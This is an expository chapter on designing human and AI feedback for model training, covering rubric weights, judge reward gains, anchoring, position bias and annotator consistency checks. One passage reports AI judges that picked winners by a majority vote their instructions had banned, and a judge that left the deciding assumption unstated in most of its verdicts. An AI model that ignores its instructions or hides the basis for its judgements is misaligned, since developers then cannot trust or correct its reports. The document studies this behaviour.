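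One safeguard is to fix the weights of broad categories before dividing them into criteria. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric with 129 criteria in 12 categories. Each criterion's weight comes from one of four importance levels, but each category's total weight stays the same in every task, so adding a fifth formatting check doesn't increase the total weight of formatting. Someone still has to choose the number of categories, and a developer who divides formatting into two categories brings the bias back.

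### How experts assign points

For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points according to its importance. A response receives the points for every criterion it meets, including negative points for harmful content, and its score is the total divided by the maximum possible.

This resembles the direct importance method, which did worst in Fischer's experiments. However, a pass-or-fail criterion has a fixed range, from failing to passing, which doesn't stretch when the set of responses changes. If every response passes, the criterion doesn't affect their order. In one sense, therefore, the physicians did have a range to consider, and the main problem of the stretched scale doesn't arise.

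A pass-or-fail criterion doesn't specify how bad a failure is. In a rubric for the tenant, a letter fails "States the correct deadline" if it leaves out the deadline or gives a date two weeks too late. An expert who pictures the omission might assign the criterion 3 points, while one who pictures the wrong date might assign 9, though neither is wrong about its importance. The rubric's writer can fix this by describing what both passing and failing look like, or by splitting the criterion into points for stating the right date and a penalty for stating a wrong one.

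Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked the weights in other expert-written rubrics, taken from two benchmarks of professional and computer tasks. An AI model played five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. Of the 48 rubrics that could be scored, 10 tended to give more points to the criteria that fewer of these simulated experts considered essential. The average correlation between weights and votes was positive but weak, at about 0.2.

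The result is a reason to check the weights, but it doesn't prove that the experts were wrong. The panel was artificial, and when the average correlation is weak, some rubrics would have negative correlations by chance. An essential criterion can also deserve a modest weight if failing it does limited harm. Aich and colleagues' other measure is easier to interpret. For each rubric, they calculated the score of a response that failed only the essential criterion with the fewest points. On average, such a response kept 95% of the marks.

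### When an AI judge changes the weights

Many developers let an AI judge decide whether a response meets each criterion, and they often use its confidence as the score instead of a plain pass or fail. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that this alters the weights. They call the gap between a judge's average score for responses that meet a criterion and its average for those that don't the reward gain. The weight that a criterion really has is then

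effective weight = stated weight × reward gain.

Suppose a developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and tone 0.3, but the judge recognises a kind tone confidently and is unsure about law. If the gap between its scores for better and worse responses is 30 points for tone and 10 for accuracy, the effective weights are 9 (0.3 × 30) for tone and 7 (0.7 × 10) for accuracy. Tone then counts for more than accuracy in training, although the developer specified the opposite.

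Rescaling each criterion so that the gaps are equal, as the range correction did for the letters, can make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale each criterion so that responses that failed it averaged 0 and responses that met it averaged 1. They then ranked groups of responses by total score, with equal weights, and counted how often the whole order matched the correct one, which depended on how many criteria each response met. With a small judge, Mistral-7B, equalising the gaps reduced the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 70.26%.

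To see why, suppose the judge's scores vary at random by about 4 points on both criteria. Equalising divides accuracy's scores by 10 and tone's by 30, so the random variation becomes 0.4 for accuracy and 0.13 for tone. Before equalising, both criteria added the same amount of noise to the total. Afterwards, accuracy, which the judge is bad at assessing, adds three times as much as tone. A small gap often means that the judge can hardly tell success from failure, and the low effective weight that comes with it reduces the influence of poor evidence.

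Fan and colleagues separate the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

reward difference = base signal + imbalance + residual.

The base signal is what the difference would be if all the gaps were equal and the judge made no random errors. The imbalance is positive when the better response meets the criteria with large gaps, and negative when the worse response does. The residual is the random error. In Mistral-7B's original scores, 99.00% of pairs with a positive imbalance were in the right order, compared with 86.44% of those with a negative one. Unequal gaps therefore make some pairs more likely to be ordered correctly and others less likely. Equalising the gaps removes the imbalance but enlarges the residual.

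The five-point fall probably overstates the harm from equalising the gaps. When all the responses to a prompt met a criterion, or none did, there was no gap to equalise, so Fan and colleagues left the scores unchanged. The average gap on that original scale was about 22, so noise in the unchanged scores could outweigh the rescaled ones, whose gap was 1. Probabilities give a fairer comparison because they already run from 0 to 1. With these, the share of perfect rankings fell from 74.58% to 71.70%. It also fell with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, from 85.13% to 82.49%, so the finding still holds, but the effect is smaller.

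Their own remedy limits extreme scores without equalising anything. For each prompt, the software divides all the judge's scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer one, so that no single criterion can dominate. The share of perfect rankings rose from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B, and from 84.89% to 85.37% with Qwen3.6-27B, a gain of only two groups out of 417 for the latter. A model trained with the limited scores reached 52.24 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, against 45.83 for one trained with the original scores.

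Stated weights can fail even when they are correct by definition. In another test, Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by giving hard requirements 3 points and soft ones 1. Applying the same 3-to-1 weights to the judges' scores produced worse rankings than equal weights in four of ten settings and equally good ones in two. A developer who has carefully elicited weights from experts therefore still has to measure the judge's gap on each criterion before assuming that the weights have their intended effect.

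### Testing whether a rubric settles the winner

Many rubrics list criteria without specifying how to trade them off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for whether such a rubric can decide between two responses, A and B. The developer first states a range of acceptable weights. The test then subtracts B's value from A's and finds the smallest and largest differences across that range. If both are positive, A wins, and if both are negative, B wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't determine which response is better.

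On the original scales, letter A leads by 1 point on accuracy and trails by 4 on tone. If w is the weight on accuracy,

A − B = w × 1 − (1 − w) × 4 = 5w − 4.

The two letters tie when w is 0.8. If the developer accepts any weight from 0.6 to 0.75, the difference runs from −1 to −0.25, so B wins at every weight in that interval. If the developer accepts any weight from 0.6 to 0.9, the difference runs from −1 to +0.5, and the developer must make a further value judgement to pick a winner. Using an interval is often more honest than using a single weight, because people's weights shift with the range of scores on a criterion and, as in the earlier example of choosing and rating, with the response mode.

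AI judges tend to name a winner even when the criteria conflict and they have been told not to. Pan and colleagues gave six open models the exact results of comparisons on five pass-or-fail criteria, so the models didn't have to assess any text. The instructions allowed a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and they banned weights, priorities and majority votes. Every model handled the clear cases perfectly. In 1,345 cases where each response was better on at least one criterion, the models picked a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Some choices changed when the two responses swapped places. All 577 that stayed the same favoured the response that was ahead on more criteria, which is the majority vote the instructions had banned.

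These models were small or had their reasoning mode turned off. With reasoning on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But better reasoning doesn't supply a missing trade-off. When a newer judge, GPT-6.1-sol, read the responses themselves under a rubric with no stated trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. In 119 of those, it didn't mention the assumption that decided the verdict. Nobody had told it not to pick a winner, but a developer who trains on such verdicts adopts an exchange rate between criteria that no one has chosen or written down.

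### What human scores add

Pan and colleagues then applied the same strict rule to scores from people. In MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, four evaluators judge each pair of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and say which is better overall. When the rule used an evaluator's own scores, it contradicted her overall verdict in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When it used the average scores of the other three evaluators, it contradicted her verdict in 780 (28.8%). The gap between these rates was about the same when the rule used the scores of just one other evaluator, so averaging didn't cause it.

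The 0.6% figure probably understates the disagreement, because someone who has already decided that A is better may raise its scores on the separate criteria to match. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to put all the effort into setting weights. The strict rule uses no particular weights, so the extra disagreement came entirely from people scoring the same responses differently.

Allowing a modest range of weights settles more comparisons, but less accurately. HUMAINE, another dataset of human judgements, has four criteria. The strict rule settled 78.0% of its 30,425 comparisons and contradicted people's overall verdict in 0.9% of the cases where they had named a winner. Pan and colleagues then allowed each weight to be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40. A response that is ahead on three criteria and behind on one now wins, because the three weights total at least 0.60 and the fourth is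 at most 0.40. This settled another 756 comparisons, with a higher error rate of 3.9%.

A developer can also use the range to protect one criterion. In a variant, Pan and colleagues let the weight on trust and safety rise to 0.55 and the others fall to 0.10. A response that is ahead on everything except safety then has a worst-case difference of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so it does not count as the winner under the rule. A developer could protect legal accuracy in the tenant's letters the same way.

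The undecided cases are a good use of human time. A rule with equal weights picked a winner in 26,710 of the HUMAINE comparisons. The 0.20-to-0.40 weight range left only 8.3% of those undecided, but they contained 263 of the rule's 487 errors.

If nobody can name a range of acceptable weights, the developer can infer one from an annotator's choices, though a few choices will only narrow the range, not determine exact weights. An annotator who prefers letter B to letter A, for example, shows that her weight on accuracy is below 0.8. Pan and colleagues inferred ranges from up to four earlier choices by each of 80 MultiPref evaluators. For two evaluators, no set of weights could fit all their choices. For the rest, the inferred ranges settled 110 more comparisons than the strict rule. Evaluators had named a winner in 106 of these, and the inferred ranges contradicted them in 16 (15%).

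### Learned weights

For each prompt, Yang and colleagues have an AI model compare the criteria two at a time to set their weights. The model picks the more important criterion in each pair twice, once in each order, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. They then treat the preferred criterion as a fixed number of times more important than the other, and compute the weights from the table of these ratios using a method that Thomas Saaty published in 1977. If the comparisons contradict each other too much, the researchers give the model its earlier answers to reconsider, much as a decision analyst does when interviewing a client.

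On six benchmarks of paired responses, these weights predicted the preferred response more often than equal weights did. The smallest gain was from 80.5% to 81.8% and the largest from 72.0% to 76.2%. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once helped less, and on two benchmarks it did worse than equal weights. Yang and colleagues chose the fixed ratio and the threshold for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may make their method look better than it is.

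The weights depend on the ratio used whenever one criterion is ranked above another, and no one has judged what that ratio should be. Suppose the model ranks accuracy above practicality and practicality above tone. With a ratio of 2, Saaty's method gives weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, so accuracy counts 2.5 times as much as tone. With a ratio of 4, the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, and accuracy counts more than six times as much. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmarks hardly changed for ratios of 2 or more, so the choice may seldom affect which response wins. It would matter more in a close conflict like the one between letters A and B.

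Comparing criteria in pairs doesn't remove the splitting bias either. If accuracy is twice as important as tone, their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Replacing tone with politeness and warmth, each half as important as accuracy, changes the weights to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which raises tone's total weight from 1/3 to 1/2. Yang and colleagues tested a competing method that reduces the weight of criteria whose results rise and fall together. It addresses the splitting bias but ignores how important each criterion is.

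Fan and colleagues instead trained a small network on examples with known rankings to set weights from the judge's scores and the type of each criterion. Its weights did better than equal weights in nine of ten settings. Because the network learns from the judge's actual scores, it can make up for unequal gaps in those scores, which weights based on importance alone cannot. But a developer has to collect the rankings from people, and the weights then reflect those people's own exchange rates between criteria.

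Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model may not know enough to weigh criteria in specialised fields such as healthcare, and suggest using comparisons from experts. A housing lawyer could compare every pair of criteria in the tenant's rubric if it is short, but twenty criteria would need 190 comparisons. The designer should describe a failure on each of the two criteria and ask "Which failure would leave the tenant worse off?", because people answer "Which criterion is more important?" without considering the range.

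## Limiting the influence of anchors and order

When the housing lawyer compares the criteria in the tenant's rubric, her answers can change with the order of the criteria and with any weights an AI model has suggested beside them. Anchoring happens when a person's judgement shifts towards a number, label or suggestion they have already seen. It can happen even when the number is obviously irrelevant.

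### Arbitrary numbers

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) showed that an arbitrary anchor can change how much people offer for a product. In one experiment, 55 business students considered six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real sales. Students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth offered an average of $56.

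The students still agreed about which products were worth more. For example, over 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because an irrelevant number influences the first price and later prices are consistent with it.

The effect also occurs when people have already experienced what they are pricing. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second sound. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and the rest saw no number. When they later named the payments they required for real repeats, the average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group that saw no number. An annotator's prices can therefore pass the adding-up test even when their overall level is arbitrary.

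*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate average anchoring effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results for preferences as inconsistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger analysis, found a large average effect across many kinds of judgement, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number.

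This last finding offers feedback designers little reassurance, because Li and colleagues also found that anchors had stronger effects when they were not random, and an AI model's suggestion looks much more informative than a social security number.

### Starting points

When an analyst searches for the point at which two options seem equally good, the starting value can act as an anchor. *Influenced from the start* (Augestad, Stavem and colleagues, 2016) asked Norwegians to compare ten years in poor health with a shorter time in full health. The software changed the healthy time step by step until the two lives seemed equally good, which gave each state of health a value on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. It started each person at one of 11 points between 0 and 1, assigned at random. Moving the starting point from the lowest to the highest raised the average value by 0.19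 among the 411 people who passed basic checks, and by 0.37 among all 484.

The starting point had little effect on the order of the health states. However, each person had the same starting point throughout, just as each of Ariely and colleagues' students had the same two digits for every product. A constant anchor draws all of a person's answers towards the same value, so their order can stay the same. An annotation screen may show an AI-suggested score of 8 for one response and 4 for the next, which could change how the annotator ranks them.

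Analysts often vary the starting point. *Community-Based Values for 2009 Pandemic Influenza A H1N1 Illnesses* describes a survey that asked people how much of their lives they would give up to avoid flu. The first offer was a random amount of time between two days and two months. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* used two questionnaires, one with the tasks in ascending order and the other in descending order.

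Random starts prevent one item from gaining an advantage over another, but they may still pull every answer towards the average start. Suppose annotators move 80% of the way from the starting value to the value they would otherwise give, and the starts average 0.5. A response worth 0.9 then gets an average of 0.82, and one worth 0.1 gets 0.18. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.64. If the software records every start, the analyst can estimate the pull and correct for it:

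corrected value = (answer − 0.2 × start) / 0.8.

Another approach, often called ping-pong, is to search from both sides, as in the gamble over the tenant's summary, which began at 95% and then dropped to 20%. Brazier and Dolan (2005), in *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*, compared ping-pong with titration, in which people go through a list of probabilities from high to low and mark those they would accept. For the four health states that people valued first, titration gave values 0.04 to 0.14 higher than ping-pong. The 58 participants then switched methods for three more states, and the difference almost disappeared. Brazier and Dolan suspect that the earlier values had pulled the later ones towards them.

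The two methods differed in more than search order, because an interviewer conducted the ping-pong version with a visual aid. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a two-sided search is neutral.

A third option is bisection, which halves the remaining range with each question. *Time trade-off* notes that the number of questions is then fixed, so people can't finish sooner by choosing their answers strategically. The analyst can also interleave several searches, asking one question about the summary, one about a letter, then another about the summary. This gives the annotator less opportunity to repeat her last answer out of habit, though switching between responses takes more effort.

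### Reviewing an AI model's suggestions

An annotation interface can contain many anchors: a pre-filled label, an AI suggestion, a slider's default position, the first response shown, the previous item, and a question the software chose based on earlier answers. Two large experiments examined suggestions.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 possible labels. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's suggested labels listed below the text, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form.

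| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also applied | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also applied | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average accuracy score (F1), using people's labels as the correct answers | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The 38% came from the group with highlighted labels, while the accuracy score with suggestions came from the group that saw a plain list. Suggestions also changed what the data showed about the community. A majority found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when there were no suggestions, and 19 with the plain list.

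These increases may have occurred because people deferred to GPT-4 against their better judgement, or because its suggestions pointed out themes they had missed, since it's easy to overlook one of 20 labels. People given suggestions didn't fail significantly more comprehension checks than people without them, but the study had no independent set of correct answers to show whether the suggestions made the labels more accurate. Either way, the 0.79 is an unreliable measure of GPT-4's performance, because GPT-4 had influenced the labels used to assess it.

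Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten, under conditions that varied at random in three ways:

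- People who rejected a figure either had to enter the correct one or could simply move on.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- The most accurate 10% either would or would not receive a bonus of £0.75.

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven figures, of which four were wrong. People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors, as the paper's abstract reports, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. The effect on accuracy depends on the quality of the suggestions. If nearly all were wrong, reluctance to reject them would lower accuracy.

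Neither the first three figures nor the bonus had a clear effect. The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Someone reviewing an AI model's assessment of the tenant's letter might notice a mistyped date but miss a misapplied law. People with more favourable views of AI also let more errors through, although this is a correlation and only some participants answered the survey about their views.

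Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that the effort of correcting doesn't influence the verdict. Every group in their experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how far the suggestions moved people from the answers they would have given alone.

Neither experiment asked people which of two responses they preferred. Labelling themes is the closer comparison because it leaves room for interpretation. An annotator comparing two letters is less likely to overlook an option than someone choosing from 20 labels, so a suggestion may influence her less. But she has no table of correct figures to check, so it may influence her more. The rise from 40% to over 80% is therefore a reason to test for the effect in preference data, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is there.

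A developer could run that test with pairs on which two AI judges disagree. One random group of annotators would see the first judge's choice, another would see the second judge's, and a third would see neither. All the suggestions would be genuine, and the differences between the groups would show how much seeing a suggestion affected annotators' choices.

### Estimating the advantage of coming first

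The order of two responses can influence a choice even when the screen contains no suggestion. Suppose response A wins 65% of the time when it appears first and 50% when it appears second. If being first adds the same amount to any response's log-odds, then

log-odds when A is first = A's quality lead + position advantage

log-odds when A is second = A's quality lead − position advantage.

The observed log-odds are ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, and ln(0.50/0.50), or 0. Half their sum is A's quality lead, and half their difference is the advantage of being first:

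quality lead = (0.62 + 0)/2 = 0.31

position advantage = (0.62 − 0)/2 = 0.31.

A's lead in quality equals the advantage of being shown first, so the two cancel when A is shown second. A developer who always showed A first would have recorded a lead of 0.62, twice the correct figure, while one who always showed it second would have concluded that the responses were equally good.

With 200 labels in each order, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.10. With 20 in each order, it is about 0.32, larger than the estimates themselves. Developers rarely collect hundreds of labels for one pair, but they can estimate a common position advantage from the whole dataset by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model:

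log-odds of choosing the first response = r(first) − r(second) + position advantage.

This assumes that position matters equally for every pair. The developer can check by fitting separate values for long and short responses, since an annotator may read the second of two long responses less carefully.

Randomising the order gives each response an equal chance of appearing first. Over many items, the bias averages out and no longer favours any particular kind of response, but each label is still biased. With a position advantage of 0.31, annotators choose the first of two equally good responses 58% of the time. If the dataset has one label for each pair, the developer cannot tell which labels depended on position.

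Averaging can also make real differences look smaller. If A's quality lead is 1.0 and the position advantage is 1.5, A wins 92% of the time when shown first and 38% when shown second. The average is 65%, which implies a lead of only 0.62. Including the position advantage in the model avoids this error, but the software has to record the order. Beck and colleagues could not analyse order effects because their annotation tool had not saved the order of the tables.

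Counterbalancing is stricter than randomising because it gives each pair the same number of labels in each order instead of leaving the split to chance. When each pair gets only one label, the developer can balance the order across a larger group of pairs, for example by putting each AI model's responses first half the time. Showing one annotator a pair in both orders also tests her consistency, though she may remember her earlier choice.

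### The previous item

A mediocre letter may look good after a terrible one. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research by some of the same authors, which found that item order affects people's labels. A designer can randomise the order for each annotator, so that the same letter doesn't always follow the terrible one. Starting every batch with the same strong and weak examples would also give annotators a common standard. These examples are anchors too, but the designer can choose them deliberately.

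*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) summarises research showing that AI judges' verdicts can also depend on the order of the responses, and that earlier scores can influence later ones. Valencia-Clavijo also ran an experiment that gave six small open models a low or high number before asking what percentage of United Nations members belonged to some group, such as African countries. He calculated the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. The high number usually raised the average answer, by amounts that varied greatly between models.

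These models, which included GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, are far weaker than current AI judges, and they were estimating facts rather than comparing responses. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how strongly a current judge would react to anchors. Still, the developer can prevent anchoring with little effort by starting a new conversation for each item and each criterion, so that the judge has no earlier scores to follow. This works better than telling the judge to ignore them, since research that Valencia-Clavijo cites found that prompts have a limited effect on anchoring. A new conversation doesn't remove position bias, so the judge still needs to see each pair in both orders.

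### A procedure for each anchor

| Anchor | Procedure | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled label | Leave all options blank and require a click | Annotators may still click whatever takes least effort |
| AI suggestion | Ask for an answer first, then show the suggestion, and save both answers | Annotators may defend their first answer |
| Default slider position | Hide the handle until the annotator clicks on the scale | The numbers on the scale can still influence her |
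| First response shown | Counterbalance and record the order, and include a position advantage in the model | Single labels stay biased |
| Previous item | Randomise the order for each annotator and record it | Annotators still compare neighbouring items |
| Adaptive query | Randomise the first query and repeat some from outside the narrowed range | The repeats use up some of the time saved |

The advice on sliders is an inference from the health experiments, where a starting value played a similar role. Hiding the handle also means that a midpoint score cannot come from someone who never touched the slider.

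Adaptive queries need repeats because one mistake can rule out the right answer. Suppose an annotator is indifferent between the tenant's summary and the gamble at a probability of 40%. A bisection search starts at 50%, where she should take the gamble, but she misreads the question and chooses the summary. The software now searches only between 50% and 100%, so the result will be at least 10 points too high, however carefully she answers from then on. Asking about 45% near the end would reveal the mistake.

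### The cost of withholding suggestions

Annotators may take longer without AI suggestions. Beck and colleagues cite research in which suggestions reduced annotation time and cost. Schroeder and colleagues found no saving. Their annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them. But annotators who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were, so the comparison overstates how much the suggestions slowed them down.

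The greater drawback may be that annotators miss errors. An AI model might detect that a letter to the tenant cites a law that no longer applies, which few annotators would discover. The designer can show them that fact, with a link to the current law, without showing which letter the model ranks higher. The model should check both letters, because listing the faults of only one would amount to recommending the other.

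Collecting an answer both before and after showing the suggestion preserves the annotator's independent judgement, but she has to consider the pair twice. If that is too expensive for the whole dataset, the developer can withhold suggestions on a random tenth of the items and compare their labels with those of the rest. Annotators should never see an AI model's suggestions on items used to evaluate that model.

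## Checking whether each annotator is consistent

Blank forms and balanced orders protect an annotator's answer from influences the designer anticipated. She may still choose the legal summary for the tenant on Monday and the letter on Thursday. This inconsistency would not show up in most preference datasets, because each annotator sees each pair only once. To measure her consistency, the designer has to add questions whose answers should agree.

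### Six checks

Health economists already use such questions in discrete choice experiments, which are surveys where people choose repeatedly between options described by a few attributes. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* repeated its fifth question near the end to see whether people's preferences were stable. Its last question included a clearly superior option, to see whether they were still paying attention. Six checks of this kind would work in AI feedback:

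| Check | What the annotator sees | What a failure suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed repeat | The same pair, days later | A weak or absent preference, or a lapse of attention | A bias present both times |
| Reversed order | The same pair with the responses swapped | She chooses by position | A bias towards length or tone |
| Equivalent wording | The same question in different words | Her answer depends on the wording | A misreading that both wordings allow |
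| Dominated option | A letter, and the same letter with a wrong deadline | She didn't read it or misunderstood the task | Trouble with closer comparisons |
| Identical pair | The same letter twice | She picks a side when there is nothing to choose between | Carelessness about real differences |
| Cycle | A against B, B against C, and A against C | No single order fits her choices | Any steady rule, such as picking the longest |

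Some surveys combine the first two checks. *Parental preferences for a mandatory vaccination scheme in England*, for example, swapped the options when it repeated a question. This saves a question but makes a failure harder to interpret. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response will contradict herself on every reversed repeat, just like someone who keeps changing her mind. If half the repeats keep the original order, she'll agree with herself on all of those, and the designer can see that she is choosing by position.

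Equivalent wordings of a question are hard to write. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking whether a response is accurate and then whether it is "accurate and complete". An annotator can answer yes and then no without contradicting herself, because the second question adds a criterion.

Cycles are a weak test of carelessness. Suppose an annotator has a definite order for three letters but makes a mistake in 20% of comparisons. She'll produce a cycle if she gets only the comparison of best and worst wrong, or gets only that one right:

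0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

An annotator who clicks at random produces a cycle in 25% of triples. With rates this close, the designer would need many triples to tell the two annotators apart.

Evidence from health surveys also suggests starting with repeated questions. In *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019) developed a program that runs up to six validity tests on a dataset, and they collected results from active researchers. People failed the stability test, which uses repeated questions, more often than any other. Only three datasets allowed a test for cycles, and that test found none. The most common test checked for attribute dominance, which occurs when someone always chooses the option that is better on one attribute. An annotator who always picks the longer response would fail it. Johnson and colleagues note that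 researchers rarely report such tests, although most datasets allow several even when nobody planned for them.

None of the six checks can detect an annotator who consistently misreads the question. If she thinks "better able to deal with their problem" means "better informed about the law", she will prefer the summary every time, in either position, and still spot the wrong deadline.

### From agreement to error

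Suppose an annotator has a usual answer to each question but gives the other answer with probability e. Her two answers to a repeated question agree if both are usual or both are unusual:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Turned round, this gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If she agrees with herself 68% of the time, the square root is √0.36, or 0.6, and e is 0.20. Her two answers conflict about a third of the time, even though each differs from her usual answer only a fifth of the time, because a slip on either occasion can cause a conflict.

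These slips aren't always errors. Under Bradley-Terry, an annotator picks a response with a lead of 1.0 only 73% of the time, so she should agree with herself in 0.73² + 0.27², or 61%, of repeats. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes that in choice experiments, an inconsistent answer to a repeated question doesn't violate random utility theory, the family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. Low agreement is therefore normal when two letters are similar in quality, but it is a worse sign when one has the wrong deadline.

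The formula assumes that there are only two possible answers, that e is the same for every question, and that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. If e varies, the formula underestimates the average error rate. Suppose an annotator is certain about half the pairs and guesses on the rest. She agrees with herself on all the pairs she is certain about and on 50% of the others, or 75% overall. The formula gives an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%, and all the errors are in the pairs where she guesses.

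Memory also makes annotators look more reliable than they are. If an annotator remembers a share m of her first answers and repeats them, then

agreement = m + (1 − m) × ((1 − e)² + e²).

When e is 0.20 and m is 0.5, agreement rises from 68% to 84%, and a designer who ignores memory will calculate an error rate of about 9%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and repeating it in a different session where possible. An annotator may still remember a distinctive letter.

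### Two retests

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few retests of preferences between chatbot responses. Its 87 participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

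| First answer | Same response preferred three days later | Agreement | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 |

The error rates are approximate because the form also had an "about the same" option. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as disagreeing, although she hadn't reversed her preference.

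The sample is also very small. If the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would be about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to an error rate of 12% to 31%. The true uncertainty is greater because only ten people supplied the answers. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

It is still plausible that slight preferences change more often, as a random utility model predicts. But based on the answers to 29 repeated questions, the researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model. That left 291 of the 673 pairs that had a preferred response, so they discarded more than half of the preferences. Many of the discarded answers were probably weak preferences that a developer could still have used.

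The paper also describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% retest agreement, but the ceiling on accuracy is higher than that. Retest agreement compares two answers that can each be wrong, whereas accuracy compares a prediction with only one such answer. If e is 0.15, a model that always predicted each annotator's usual answer would match 85% of the labels.

Other judgements can be much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5. Each annotator rated three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the order of the responses swapped. For similarity of meaning, 19 of the 24 repeated ratings matched the original and the rest differed by one point. When the two responses were identical, annotators gave the top rating in 46 of 48 judgements.

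Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, and the annotators may have remembered ratings from earlier in the same session. The study also shows that self-agreement is weak evidence of a shared standard. When rating meaning, every annotator stayed within a point of her own earlier rating, but different annotators were within a point of each other only 81.5% of the time.

### What a changed answer may mean

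A retest shows that an answer changed but not why. Besides non-attitudes and constructed preferences, Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two other kinds of answer. Measurement artifacts occur when the task fails, for example because the annotator misread a response. Genuine preferences reflect her real values or tastes but may not be fully settled.

They tried these four categories on PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, a person had given scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model. The researchers read each case and assigned it to a category.

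| Category | Example of scores from one person | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen annotators |
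| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

The three scores for the greeting are hard to explain by any real preference, so the cases are good evidence that non-attitudes occur. They don't show how often, because the researchers selected them for their conflicting scores. The 57% is a share of the conflicts, not of all annotations.

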